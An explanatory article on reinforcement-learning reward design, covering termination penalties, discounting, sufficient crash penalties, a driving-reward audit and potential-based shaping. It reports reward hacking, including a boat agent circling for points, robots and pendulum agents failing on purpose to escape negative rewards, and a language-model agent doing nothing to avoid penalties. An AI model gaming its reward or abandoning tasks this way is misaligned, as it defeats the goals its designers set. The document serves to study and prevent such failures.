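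Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the equivalence to make learning easier. They train a network to predict an episode's total reward from what has happened so far, and reward the agent at each step with the change in that prediction. With perfect predictions, the agent would be rewarded immediately for each action's effect on the expected return. If only surviving robots are rewarded, a robot that intends to be careful later would receive 10 for a careful first move and 9.9 for a fast one, and could compare them without waiting for the episode to end. In practice, the network has to learn its predictions from completed episodes, which takes time and can introduce spurious rewards. In tests on 52 Atari games, the method learned faster on average than the algorithm it was built on in 32 and more slowly in 20.

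### What the agent must know

Past earnings matter to the next move only under an override, because under termination only or a fixed penalty the robot keeps them whatever happens. For example, a robot at the start with five steps left should gamble, as the jammed robot did. A robot that has already covered 5 metres and also has five steps left should be careful, because care brings it 10 points and a single fast move brings 9.9. If the agent's input includes only the time and the ground in front of it, it can't tell these situations apart and has to choose the same policy for both.

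So the state has to include the running total. This also applies to survivor-only reward, which never gives the agent a running total but bases the final reward on it. In some tasks the state already contains this information, for example if the robot can see how far it is from the start. Otherwise the designer has to add it.

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study a broader class of objectives that depend on the whole return, such as avoiding the worst outcomes or hitting a particular score. They add a quantity called the stock to the state and update it after each reward:

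$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma}$$

If the stock starts at zero and there is no discounting, the stock is the running total of rewards. With discounting, the division by $\gamma$ gives older rewards more weight, so that past rewards are on the same scale as the next one. An agent that observes the stock can pursue many of these objectives without remembering its whole history.

The time remaining belongs in the state for the same reason. Pardo and colleagues built a two-state problem in which an agent can either wait and receive no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that cannot observe the time remaining cannot carry out this plan, so the best it can do is never jump.

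### How discounting separates the two schedules

Discounting shrinks a late repayment more than the early rewards it was meant to cancel. Suppose an agent receives 1 point at each of ten steps and repays all 10 at the eleventh. Without discounting, the return is zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is

$$(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^9) - 0.9^{10} \times 10 = 6.51 - 3.49 = 3.03$$

after rounding. The agent makes a profit of 3.03 points from an episode that the designer meant to score as zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the profit is 0.52. To cancel the earlier payments exactly, the repayment has to equal the stock, which by then is 18.68 points at 0.9 and 10.57 at 0.99.

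At the common discount factor of 0.99, the net return of 0.52 is small, but it grows with the length of the episode. After a thousand rewards of 1, an equal penalty of 1,000 takes only about 0.04 off a discounted return of about 100. An agent about to fall still faces the penalty at almost full size and has good reason to avoid it. But the penalty has little effect on a choice early in the episode that will lead to a fall much later.

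Discounting also shrinks the future reward that makes care worthwhile at the start. Suppose the ten-step robot receives per-step reward, with a penalty for falling equal to all the reward earned so far, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is then to make two fast moves and be careful from then on, which gives a discounted return of 6.83, against 6.51 for constant care. The robot falls in 19% of episodes under this policy. With a single episode-end reward for surviving, constant care remains best, because every survivor receives the reward at the same step and discounting shrinks it equally in each case. The two reward schedules therefore have different best policies at 0.9, although they had the same one without discounting. At 0.99, constant care is best under both schedules in this example.

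Termination only becomes more dangerous as well. At 0.9, the discounted future is never worth 8 points to a robot with ten steps, so it moves fast throughout and falls in 65% of episodes. (Designers can avoid the repayment problem with shaping rewards based on a potential, a score given to each state, since these can be made to cancel exactly at any discount factor.)

Rudin and colleagues found a related effect. Their robot received its main reward at the end, but it also received small penalties along the way for things like motor torque, and these were larger when it walked. Discounting gave later penalties less weight, so the robot learned to stand still until the last moment and then sprint for the target. To discourage this, they added a penalty for standing almost still more than half a metre from the target.

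### When every step costs reward

In the cases so far, ending the episode has always reduced the agent's total reward. If the rewards ahead are negative, ending the episode increases the total instead, and failure can be the quickest way to end it.

Suppose each step uses 3 points of battery, whichever move the robot makes. A careful step now brings −2, and ten of them bring −20. The condition for care is still $V + K > 8$, but $V$ is now negative. On the first step, $V$ is −18 for a robot that plans to stay careful, so constant care is the best policy only if the penalty $K$ is more than 26. If a fall ends the episode without a penalty, the robot moves fast throughout and expects −7.82, partly because a fall stops the battery use. If it could fall on purpose, it would do so on the first step and finish with −3.

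Setting the return to zero after a fall makes this worse. After five careful steps the robot has −10 points, so a fall would raise its return to zero. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a work on norm-following agents, raises this objection to multiplying reward by zero after a violation. It also objects that two violations are then penalised no more than one, though this does not matter if the first violation ends the episode.

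*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example with four states and a reward of −1 per move. In the version without randomness, the agent can reach its goal in two moves or an unsafe state in one, and either ends the episode. The best policy is to enter the unsafe state, for a return of −1 instead of −2. This changes only if the reward for entering it is below −2.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions, and show that the agent treats death as equivalent to a state with zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative and a positive reward is available, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If rewards are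 always negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore reverses its behaviour, although the ranking of outcomes while the agent is alive stays the same.

Ordinary learning algorithms do the same in practice. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum, in a task where letting it fall ends the episode. The original rewards were all positive. When Kobayashi subtracted 10 from each, making them all negative, two algorithms learned to let the pendulum fall almost immediately. One algorithm's average score over 12 training runs dropped from 5,500.9 to 35.6, and the other's dropped from 8,662.3 to 35.5.

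Kobayashi describes this as an overestimate of the value of failure, caused by the usual assumption that the value after a termination is zero. The subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged only if the agent cannot change the length of the episode. Here it can, although the paper treats the subtraction as harmless. The agents were maximising the return they were given, which is higher for a short run of negative rewards than for a long one. Kobayashi's remedy is to make the algorithm assume a deliberately low value after a termination, which raised the scores on the negative rewards to 6,019.9 and 8,132.1.

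The same thing happened on a physical robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar, which had to learn to swing. Its reward was negative at every step, and the episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after termination was set to zero, as is usual, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. Kobayashi ran only three trials per method, but the result fits the simulations.

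The incentive can also appear without a designer choosing negative rewards. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and the agent is rewarded for behaviour that looks like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that one common form of this reward tends to be negative early in training, because an untrained agent is easy to recognise. Agents commonly learned to finish their episodes early instead of imitating the expert. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that isolates this bias. Every step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other, and the agent can either keep moving between two states or leave and end the episode.

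Negative rewards are a problem only if failure can end the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares several small navigation tasks. Negative rewards worked best in the tasks where only success ended the episode, because the agent could stop them only by finishing the task. In GoToDoor, which can end in several ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes and a lower success rate than rewards that could be positive or negative.

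Many language-model agents can also avoid penalties by stopping early. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a controller that manages how long a model reasons about a question. If the reward only subtracts a penalty for going over budget, the controller can gain by stopping early on questions it has not solved. The controller is therefore also penalised for wrong answers given with budget left over. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalised a language-model agent for forbidden actions but gave it no reward for completing the task. Its success rate fell to zero in every training run because the easiest way to avoid penalties was to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the "inaction trap". When they also rewarded the outcome, the agent kept working and rarely broke the rules.

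Some designers remove the incentive by keeping every step's reward above zero. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) multiplies the positive part of a robot's reward, rather than subtracting penalties from it, by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the penalties grow. A badly executed step then earns almost nothing, but its reward is never negative, so the robot cannot gain by ending the episode early.

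Strictly positive rewards give an agent a reason to delay success when success ends the episode, because it collects no reward afterwards. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with an expert that walks through two states to a goal. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move collects the reward for that move twice. With rewards from a fully trained discriminator and a discount factor of 0.99, this detour would earn over a third more than the expert's direct route.

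## How large must the penalty be, and do designers set it high enough?

The ten-step robot stops risking a fall once the penalty for falling exceeds 8 points, a threshold found by solving the whole task by hand. Designers cannot solve larger tasks this way, and many choose a penalty by intuition. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under certain conditions, some finite penalty is large enough to make the best policy safe, and they give a formula for it.

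### A sufficient penalty

An agent's failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car travelling at 80 km/h towards a pedestrian five metres away can no longer avoid hitting them. Massiani and colleagues call a state viable if at least one policy can avoid failure from there forever. We can call all other states doomed, because every policy eventually fails from them. A fatal move takes the agent from a viable state to a doomed one.

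No fatal move is ever worth making if the penalty is larger than

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\,r_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{r_{\text{fatal}}-r_{\text{safe}}}{\gamma} \;-\; V_{\min}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the longest time, in steps, that a doomed agent can put off failure. $r_{\text{doomed}}$ is the highest reward per step in any doomed state, and multiplying it by the fraction beside it gives the discounted total over the time the agent has left. The next term is the extra reward for the fatal move, divided by $\gamma$ because this move comes one step before the rest. In that term, $r_{\text{fatal}}$ is the highest reward for a move that does not keep the agent viable, and $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest reward for a move that does. $V_{\min}$ is the value of the worst viable state under the best policy that never fails.

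The bracket is therefore the most an agent could gain by failing instead of staying safe, measured from the first doomed state. If the penalty comes $T$ steps later, discounting shrinks it by a factor of $\gamma^T$, so it has to be $1/\gamma^T$ times as large as the bracket to outweigh the gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, this multiplier is about 8 for a delay of 20 steps and about 194 for a delay of 50 steps.

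The table gives the resulting penalty for a task where rewards range from 0 to 1 and an agent may have to earn no reward to stay safe.

| Delay before failure | Multiplier at $\gamma=0.9$ | Penalty at $\gamma=0.9$ | Multiplier at $\gamma=0.99$ | Penalty at $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 20 steps | 8.2 | 82 | 1.2 | 24 |
| 50 steps | 194 | 2,147 | 1.7 | 68 |

The penalty grows faster than the multiplier because a longer delay also gives the doomed agent more time to collect reward.

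These penalties are sufficient, though a particular task may need less. An example from the same paper shows that the required penalty can indeed grow exponentially. A robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing more points. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time as it falls, then hits the ground and breaks. In this case the formula gives the exact threshold. Suppose the crossing takes 5 units of time and discounting shrinks rewards by a factor of about 2.7 per unit. The penalty for breaking then has to exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit, 39 if it lasts 3, and 295 if it lasts 5.

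If the designer penalises the robot for leaving the shelf rather than for hitting the ground, a penalty of 2 is enough however long the fall. Massiani and colleagues conclude more generally that when one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one.

A more patient agent usually needs a smaller penalty, but a robot that hardly discounts future rewards needs a larger one for the shortest fall, about 6 instead of 4.4, because it counts the full loss of reward from crossing the shelf.

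Once the penalty is above the threshold, raising it further does not change the best policy. Under that policy the agent never fails and so never incurs the penalty, which means that even a penalty ten times larger leaves the value of every viable state unchanged.

### Why progress rewards raise the threshold

In another of the paper's examples, a simulated satellite has to settle at a set distance from a planet. It fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If it earns reward only for being at rest at the target, any penalty above zero is enough, because the satellite can reach the target if and only if it can still avoid failure.

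Now suppose the designer wants to give the satellite more guidance, and rewards it with 1 point per step whenever it is near the right distance. A satellite that passes through far too fast to stop also earns this reward, and the penalty has to rise to 111. If the designer instead penalises high speed and use of the thruster, the penalty has to be 136, because some satellites must now pay to save themselves. The rewards themselves are never larger than 2 points per step in either case. (The thresholds are this high partly because the example uses a discount factor of 0.6, which makes the agent very short-sighted.)

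Extra reward never raises the threshold if the agent can earn it only in viable states, and neither does extra negative reward given only in doomed states. Reward for progress often doesn't meet this condition. For example, a car that is about to crash because it is going too fast still earns a high reward for progress.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, that the agent starts in a viable state, and that a doomed agent fails within some fixed time. It also covers only exactly optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough for an agent that uses a neural network, because the network's estimates for safe and doomed states affect each other.

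They expect the result to extend to random environments if some policy can avoid failure whatever happens. But chance can make the necessary penalty much larger. If the ten-step robot's fast move had a 1% chance of a fall instead of 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 98 instead of 8, and at 0.1% it would have to exceed 998. The fast move gains about a metre each time, so the rarer the falls, the more gains each penalty has to offset. If an agent can choose actions with smaller and smaller risks, there may be no single penalty that rules them all out.

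*Safe Value Functions* suggests that when no policy is completely safe, a penalty would make the agent worse at its task, and the designer should set a limit on risk instead. Similarly, in *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason within a cost limit, the best policy stops breaking the limit as the penalty grows towards infinity, provided that some policy can stay within it. If none can, every policy has a return of minus infinity, and the penalty gives no reason to choose one over another. To avoid this, the paper suggests setting the limit high enough that most correct answers from a model trained by imitation already meet it.

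*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the definition of a viable state. A state is viable if some policy starting there can avoid failure with high probability for a set number of steps, rather than with certainty and indefinitely. Many more states in a random environment meet this definition.

Randomness can also come from the agent. Many algorithms add a bonus for varied behaviour to help the agent explore, and this bonus leaves every action with some probability, even fatal ones. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty then gives exactly the same policy as forbidding failure. But if the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as if failure were forbidden. The designer can therefore train the agent with the bonus and have it always take its most likely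 action once deployed.

### A penalty cannot hold risk at a chosen level

A designer may be willing to accept a small risk of failure. *Safe Value Functions* uses an example with two states to show that a penalty cannot reliably enforce such a limit. The agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or make a fatal move that earns 1 point. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01. If the agent makes the fatal move with probability $\theta$, its discounted risk is $0.1\,\theta$, so the designer wants $\theta = 0.1$, the highest probability within the limit. With a penalty of $p$, the agent's expected return is

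$$0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

The return is highest at $\theta = 1$, where the agent always fails, if $p$ is below 10, and at $\theta = 0$, where it never fails, if $p$ is above 10. At exactly 10, the return is zero whatever the agent does, so a policy that always fails is as good as one that stays within the limit. No penalty therefore makes $\theta = 0.1$ the only best choice.

The ten-step robot has more options, but its risk also changes in jumps. With a penalty between about 6.9 and 8, its best policy is to make one fast move on the last step, and it falls in 10% of episodes. With a penalty above 8, it never falls. A designer who would accept a 5% risk cannot get that level by adjusting the penalty and would need a separate safety constraint.

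### Two other ways to calculate a penalty

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, start from the observation that an agent often needs to look only a short way ahead. For example, a driver who can see as far as the car's stopping distance can avoid a stationary obstacle. They assume that a doomed agent fails within $H$ steps, and charge it $C$ points per step for ever after it fails. In every viable state, each safe action is then worth more than each fatal one if

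$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the task. This needs less information than the formula in *Safe Value Functions*, which depends on the rewards in doomed states and the value of the worst viable one.

The two thresholds are close. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 20 steps, $C$ has to exceed 7.2 points per step. A penalty of 7.2 at every step forever has the same discounted total as a single penalty of 72, compared with 82 in the table above. The table's figure is higher because it also allows for reward from the fatal move and in the failed state.

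Thomas and colleagues built the formula into a learning algorithm. The agent learns a model of its environment, uses it to simulate ten steps ahead, and updates $C$ from the highest and lowest rewards it has seen. They tested the algorithm on four simulated robots. For three of them, they removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward would not also encourage safety. The algorithm earned about as much reward as several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer failures.

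Both formulas apply to environments without randomness. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow randomness and leave out discounting. Their goal is to make failure as unlikely as possible, since it may not be possible to rule it out. They show that the agent will do this, whatever the details of the task reward, if the reward for failure is below both $r_{\min}$ and

$$(r_{\min} - r_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

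Here $D$ is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish the task from any starting state, excluding policies that never finish. $C$ (not the charge above) measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is 1 if the outcome depends only on those choices and approaches 0 as the outcome comes to depend only on luck.

In their four-state chain, the agent starts two moves from the goal and one move from the unsafe state, and rewards range from −1 to 0. Without randomness, $D = 2$ and $C = 1$, so the formula gives a threshold of −2, as before. In the random version, the agent's first move goes the wrong way with probability $q$, and the move to the goal fails with the same probability. At $q = 0.4$, $C$ falls to 0.2 and the formula gives −10.

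The formula is much stricter than necessary here, although the paper presents it as an exact boundary. An agent that heads for the goal reaches the unsafe state 40% of the time and has an expected return of $-1.6 + 0.4R$, where $R$ is the reward for failure. An agent that heads for the unsafe state has an expected return of $-1.07 + 0.6R$. Heading for the goal is better whenever $R$ is below about −2.7.

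Neither $D$ nor $C$ is easy to measure in a large environment, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training as the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has predicted so far. They tested this on a simulated robot that earned reward for moving towards a goal. A collision gave a reward of −1 and ended the episode. Three existing algorithms, two of which had separate safety constraints, learned to collect reward quickly but often crashed. When the estimated penalty replaced the −1, the robot crashed much less but also earned less reward.

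### Why not choose an enormous penalty?

A designer who doesn't know the threshold can, in theory, choose a penalty that is certain to exceed it. But that argument applies to the best policy, which an agent in training has not found yet.

Suppose a car earns 10 points for a completed trip and loses 100 for a crash. A skilled car that crashes once in a thousand trips averages about 9.9 points per trip. An untrained car that crashes on half its trips averages −45, while a parked car gets zero. Parking is therefore the better choice at the untrained car's current skill, and the learning algorithm trains it to stay parked. The car then gets no more practice, so it may never improve enough for driving to score better than parking.

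Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration and make the problem numerically hard to solve. They expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with a pool of lava. Agents trained with small penalties went into the lava, while large penalties made training take longer.

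### An audit of driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the rewards in 19 papers that use reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They studied ten in detail and asked the researchers for information missing from most of those papers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return for three outcomes: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway there, or stays parked.

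Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher score to a trip certain to end in a crash than to leaving the car parked, although almost anyone would leave it parked. One of the seven, from the 2017 paper that introduced the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gives the car 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage and 2 points for being fully in the wrong lane. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway gets about 501 points, a parked car gets 0, and a car that arrives gets 1,003.

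In another of the seven, a car driving at 60 km/h earned 60 points every tenth of a second. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian was 100 points, which the car could earn back in less than a fifth of a second.

Knox and colleagues calculated these totals without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Discounting makes little difference to the CARLA result. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, the progress before the crash is still worth about 158 points, and the penalties for the crash are tiny. The result means that the reward would favour putting a car on the road even if it were certain to crash halfway. It does not mean that a trained car would crash on purpose, since arriving is worth twice as much.

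### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

Two of the nine reward functions did rank a parked car above a crash. To find out how much risk they would accept, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, which is the success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If $G$ is the return for each outcome and $s$ is the probability of arriving safely, the indifference point satisfies

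$$G_{\text{parked}} = s\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-s)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two reward functions, from 2018, was for a car crossing an intersection. It charges 0.01 points per step of a fifth of a second, takes away 10 for a collision and gives 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and earns $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A crash halfway earns $-0.1 - 10 = -10.1$. A car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds and gets −1. So

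$$s = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = 0.835$$

At this rate the car completes about five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, and the attempt that ends in a crash adds another half crossing, so the car crashes once every 0.11 km. Under this reward function, any car that crashes less often than that should drive.

The stricter of the two came from *LeTS-Drive*, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, whose collision penalty rises with the square of the car's speed. It breaks even at one collision every 1.02 km. (The appendix gives the return for a crash as −515.71, which leaves out the speed term. The correct figure is about −2,342, and the published result agrees with it.)

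For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far human drivers travel between collisions reported to the police. They chose 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, the age group with the most collisions per kilometre, and multiplied their risk by 37 to account for driving over the legal alcohol limit. Driving that dangerous would be acceptable under all nine reward functions. Even under *LeTS-Drive*'s, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as these drivers and still be acceptable.

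The comparison is rough, but its flaws are too small to explain a 2,000-fold gap. Police reports leave out many minor collisions, several of the route lengths are guesses, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not have to meet real-world standards.

### Timid cars and phased-in penalties

A high penalty can teach the car not to move, which is an argument for a low one. Knox and colleagues accept this risk but argue that designers can deal with it in other ways. They can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a low penalty and raise it as the car improves.

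In the earlier example, an untrained car that crashes on half its trips averages −45 points with a penalty of 100. With a penalty of 5, it averages 2.5, so it keeps driving and learning. Once it crashes on only 1% of its trips, the designer can raise the penalty to 100 and it will still average 8.9 points. If the designer left the penalty at 5, the car would have little incentive to improve further, because eliminating the remaining crashes would gain it only 0.15 points per trip.

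Starting with a low penalty does not change which policy is best in the end, because the penalty rises to its full value. Knox and colleagues proposed this schedule but did not test it, and an agent could still become timid if the penalty rises faster than its driving improves.

The penalties in the audit may have been so low because of how designers chose them. All eight research teams that described their method had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably, which favours penalties that are easy to learn from. Knox and colleagues suggest setting rewards in money instead, so that the size of the penalty doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million.

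### The same test for racing drones

Papers on recent drone-racing systems give both the progress rewards and the crash penalties, so we can apply the same test to these systems. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes the drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where it also beat three human world champions. The team trained six neural networks to fly it. Five of these earned about 1 point per metre of progress towards the next gate and lost 10 points for a crash.

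The race was two laps of a track 76 metres long, or very roughly 300 metres of flying. If we ignore the smaller parts of the reward, a drone that finishes earns about 300 points, one that crashes halfway earns 140, and one that never takes off earns nothing. A drone that crashes scores more than one that stays on the ground as soon as it has flown 10 metres, so this reward fails the test in the same way as the seven driving rewards.

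Other recent drones have similar or smaller penalties. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), the penalty for a crash is 4 points. The version of the drone that flies by camera also earns 4 points for each gate, so passing one gate offsets a crash. *SkyDreamer* (2025) has no penalty for hitting a gate. It reports that such penalties made learning harder and added nothing to the deterrent of ending the episode, which already takes away all the drone's future reward.

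That loss of future reward may explain how reliably the Abu Dhabi drone flew. Early in the race, a crash would mean a 10-point penalty and the loss of most of the 300 points it could still earn, before discounting. In simulations with varied physics, all six networks finished about 90% of their flights. The most reliable one completed 88.4% of its 43 real flights, and most of its failures came from hardware or development problems. The crash penalty was 10 for every network, so it does not explain why some were faster and others more reliable.

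A penalty this low may suit the competition. In the main event, each team had 15 minutes to fly as often as it could, and only its fastest time counted. A team that crashed lost some time and perhaps had to make a repair, but it kept its best time so far. A delivery drone that crashed on one flight in ten would be useless, so its designer could not rely on the same reward weights.

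## Can progress rewards be added without changing the best behaviour?

A designer can add progress rewards that speed up learning without changing the best policy. The method, potential-based shaping, gives each state a score called its potential, rewards the agent for changes in that score, and subtracts the remaining score when the episode ends. Simpler progress rewards lack this guarantee, and agents have exploited them since the 1990s.

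### Rewards an agent can collect by going in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in a loop, because it earned reward on the part that approached the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

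OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions* describes a similar loop in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire and never needed to finish the race.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested this kind of bonus on two small grid maps. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one through a single opening, either in a wall or in a line of deadly lava. The task itself gives up to 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The bonus rewarded the agent whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank, with no penalty when the distance grew. An agent that shuttles between two neighbouring squares needs six moves per round trip, including turns, and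 can collect about 0.12 points each time. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating this indefinitely is worth about 2 points, roughly as much as going to the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

### Paying for changes in potential

Penalising the agent for moving away as much as it is rewarded for moving closer almost removes the incentive to go back and forth, but not entirely, because the later penalty is discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that steps one metre forward and then one metre back gains 1 point and loses a point worth only 0.9, a net gain of 0.1 for each round trip.

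Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, close this gap by building the discount factor into the payment. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns a shaping reward of

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the true reward, where $\Phi$ is the potential. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states. The agent gains by climbing and loses by descending, and no round trip makes a profit if the potential is never negative. If the potential is the number of metres covered, a robot at metre 5 that steps forward and back now receives 0.4 and then −1.5, which comes to −0.95 after discounting.

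To see why the payments cancel along any path, take an agent that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

The first bracket adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second subtracts it. The second adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ and the third subtracts it. Every potential between the first and the last disappears in this way, which leaves

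$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the agent started, which it did not choose. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Even a badly wrong potential cannot change which policy is best, though it may slow learning.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any shaping reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in at least one environment. A designer who knows enough about a particular environment may be able to use another form safely, but only this form is safe without such knowledge.

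### What remains when the episode ends

When an episode ends after $N$ steps, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can change which policy is best, because the agent's actions affect where the episode ends.

In his example, an agent is one step away from two exits, in a state with a potential of 0. The first exit has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit is worth $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$. The agent should choose the wrong exit whenever

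$$1000\gamma > 100 + 10\gamma, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > \tfrac{10}{99} \approx 0.101$$

Nearly all discount factors in use are far above this. At 0.99, the wrong exit is worth 990 points and the right one 109.9.

Grześ corrects this by setting the potential of the final state to zero, regardless of the potential function. This removes the leftover term, so the exits are worth 0 and 100 again. He had earlier proposed omitting the last shaping reward instead, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then ends with the potential of the state before the exit, which can also differ between exits.

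The correction is needed because ending the episode removes penalties that the agent would receive if it stayed in the final state forever. At every step there, it would receive $\gamma\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_N)$, a small penalty, and the discounted sum of these penalties would be exactly $-\Phi(s_N)$. Setting the final potential to zero applies the whole amount on the last step.

Without discounting, giving every ending the same potential also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. With discounting, a shared positive potential would favour policies that end the episode early, and crashing can be the quickest way to end it.

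### A robot destroyed at metre 9

Suppose a robot has to reach a door 10 metres away, and its potential is the number of metres it has covered. It is destroyed just after metre 9. Without discounting, the robot keeps 9 points of progress reward if its potential stays at 9 when the episode ends. If the final potential is set to zero instead, the last step subtracts those 9 points and the robot keeps none.

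At any discount factor, the penalty for being destroyed exactly cancels the robot's earlier progress rewards. At 0.9, a robot that covers a metre per step receives 0.9 for the first metre, 0.8 for the second, and so on down to 0.1 for the ninth. The rewards shrink because each step also deducts a tenth of the robot's new potential. The step that destroys the robot then gives −9, which brings the discounted total to zero. Simply taking back the earlier rewards would leave a positive total, because the later deduction is discounted more heavily.

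The withdrawal resembles an override to zero, except that it applies to every ending, including a successful one, rather than only to catastrophes. The table shows how much progress reward the robot keeps, without discounting and before adding any true reward.

| How the episode ends | Termination only | Override to zero | Potential-based, final potential zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed at metre 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
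| Out of time at metre 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Reaches the door | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under an override, the robot is trained to maximise progress as part of its objective, as long as it survives. This suits tasks where partial progress has some value in itself. Potential-based progress reward does not affect the final score, so it suits tasks where progress matters only as a way to reach the goal.

The true reward therefore has to separate success from catastrophe. If the robot earns 1 point for reaching the door and nothing otherwise, being destroyed scores the same as running out of time, as it does in Queue of Cars. Shaping doesn't change this. A designer who wants destruction to score lower still has to add a large enough penalty.

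Potential-based progress reward never raises the penalty needed to make the best policy safe, because it doesn't change how policies rank. In the satellite example of Massiani and colleagues, an ordinary reward for being near the right distance raised the required penalty to 111. With a potential-based reward for the same thing, any penalty above zero would still have been enough.

Setting the final potential to zero would also change the CARLA driving reward, under which a car that crashed halfway outscored a parked one. The crashed car would lose its points for distance. A car that arrived would lose them too, so the designer would have to add a reward for arriving.

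### A large payment on the last step

The robot at metre 9 receives a shaping reward of −9 on its last step whether it is destroyed or reaches the door. If reaching the door is worth 1 point, the total reward on that step is −8 for success and −9 for destruction. An agent with accurate estimates would choose success because it scores 1 point more. But an agent that has just started learning may learn to avoid the door, because both endings bring a large penalty.

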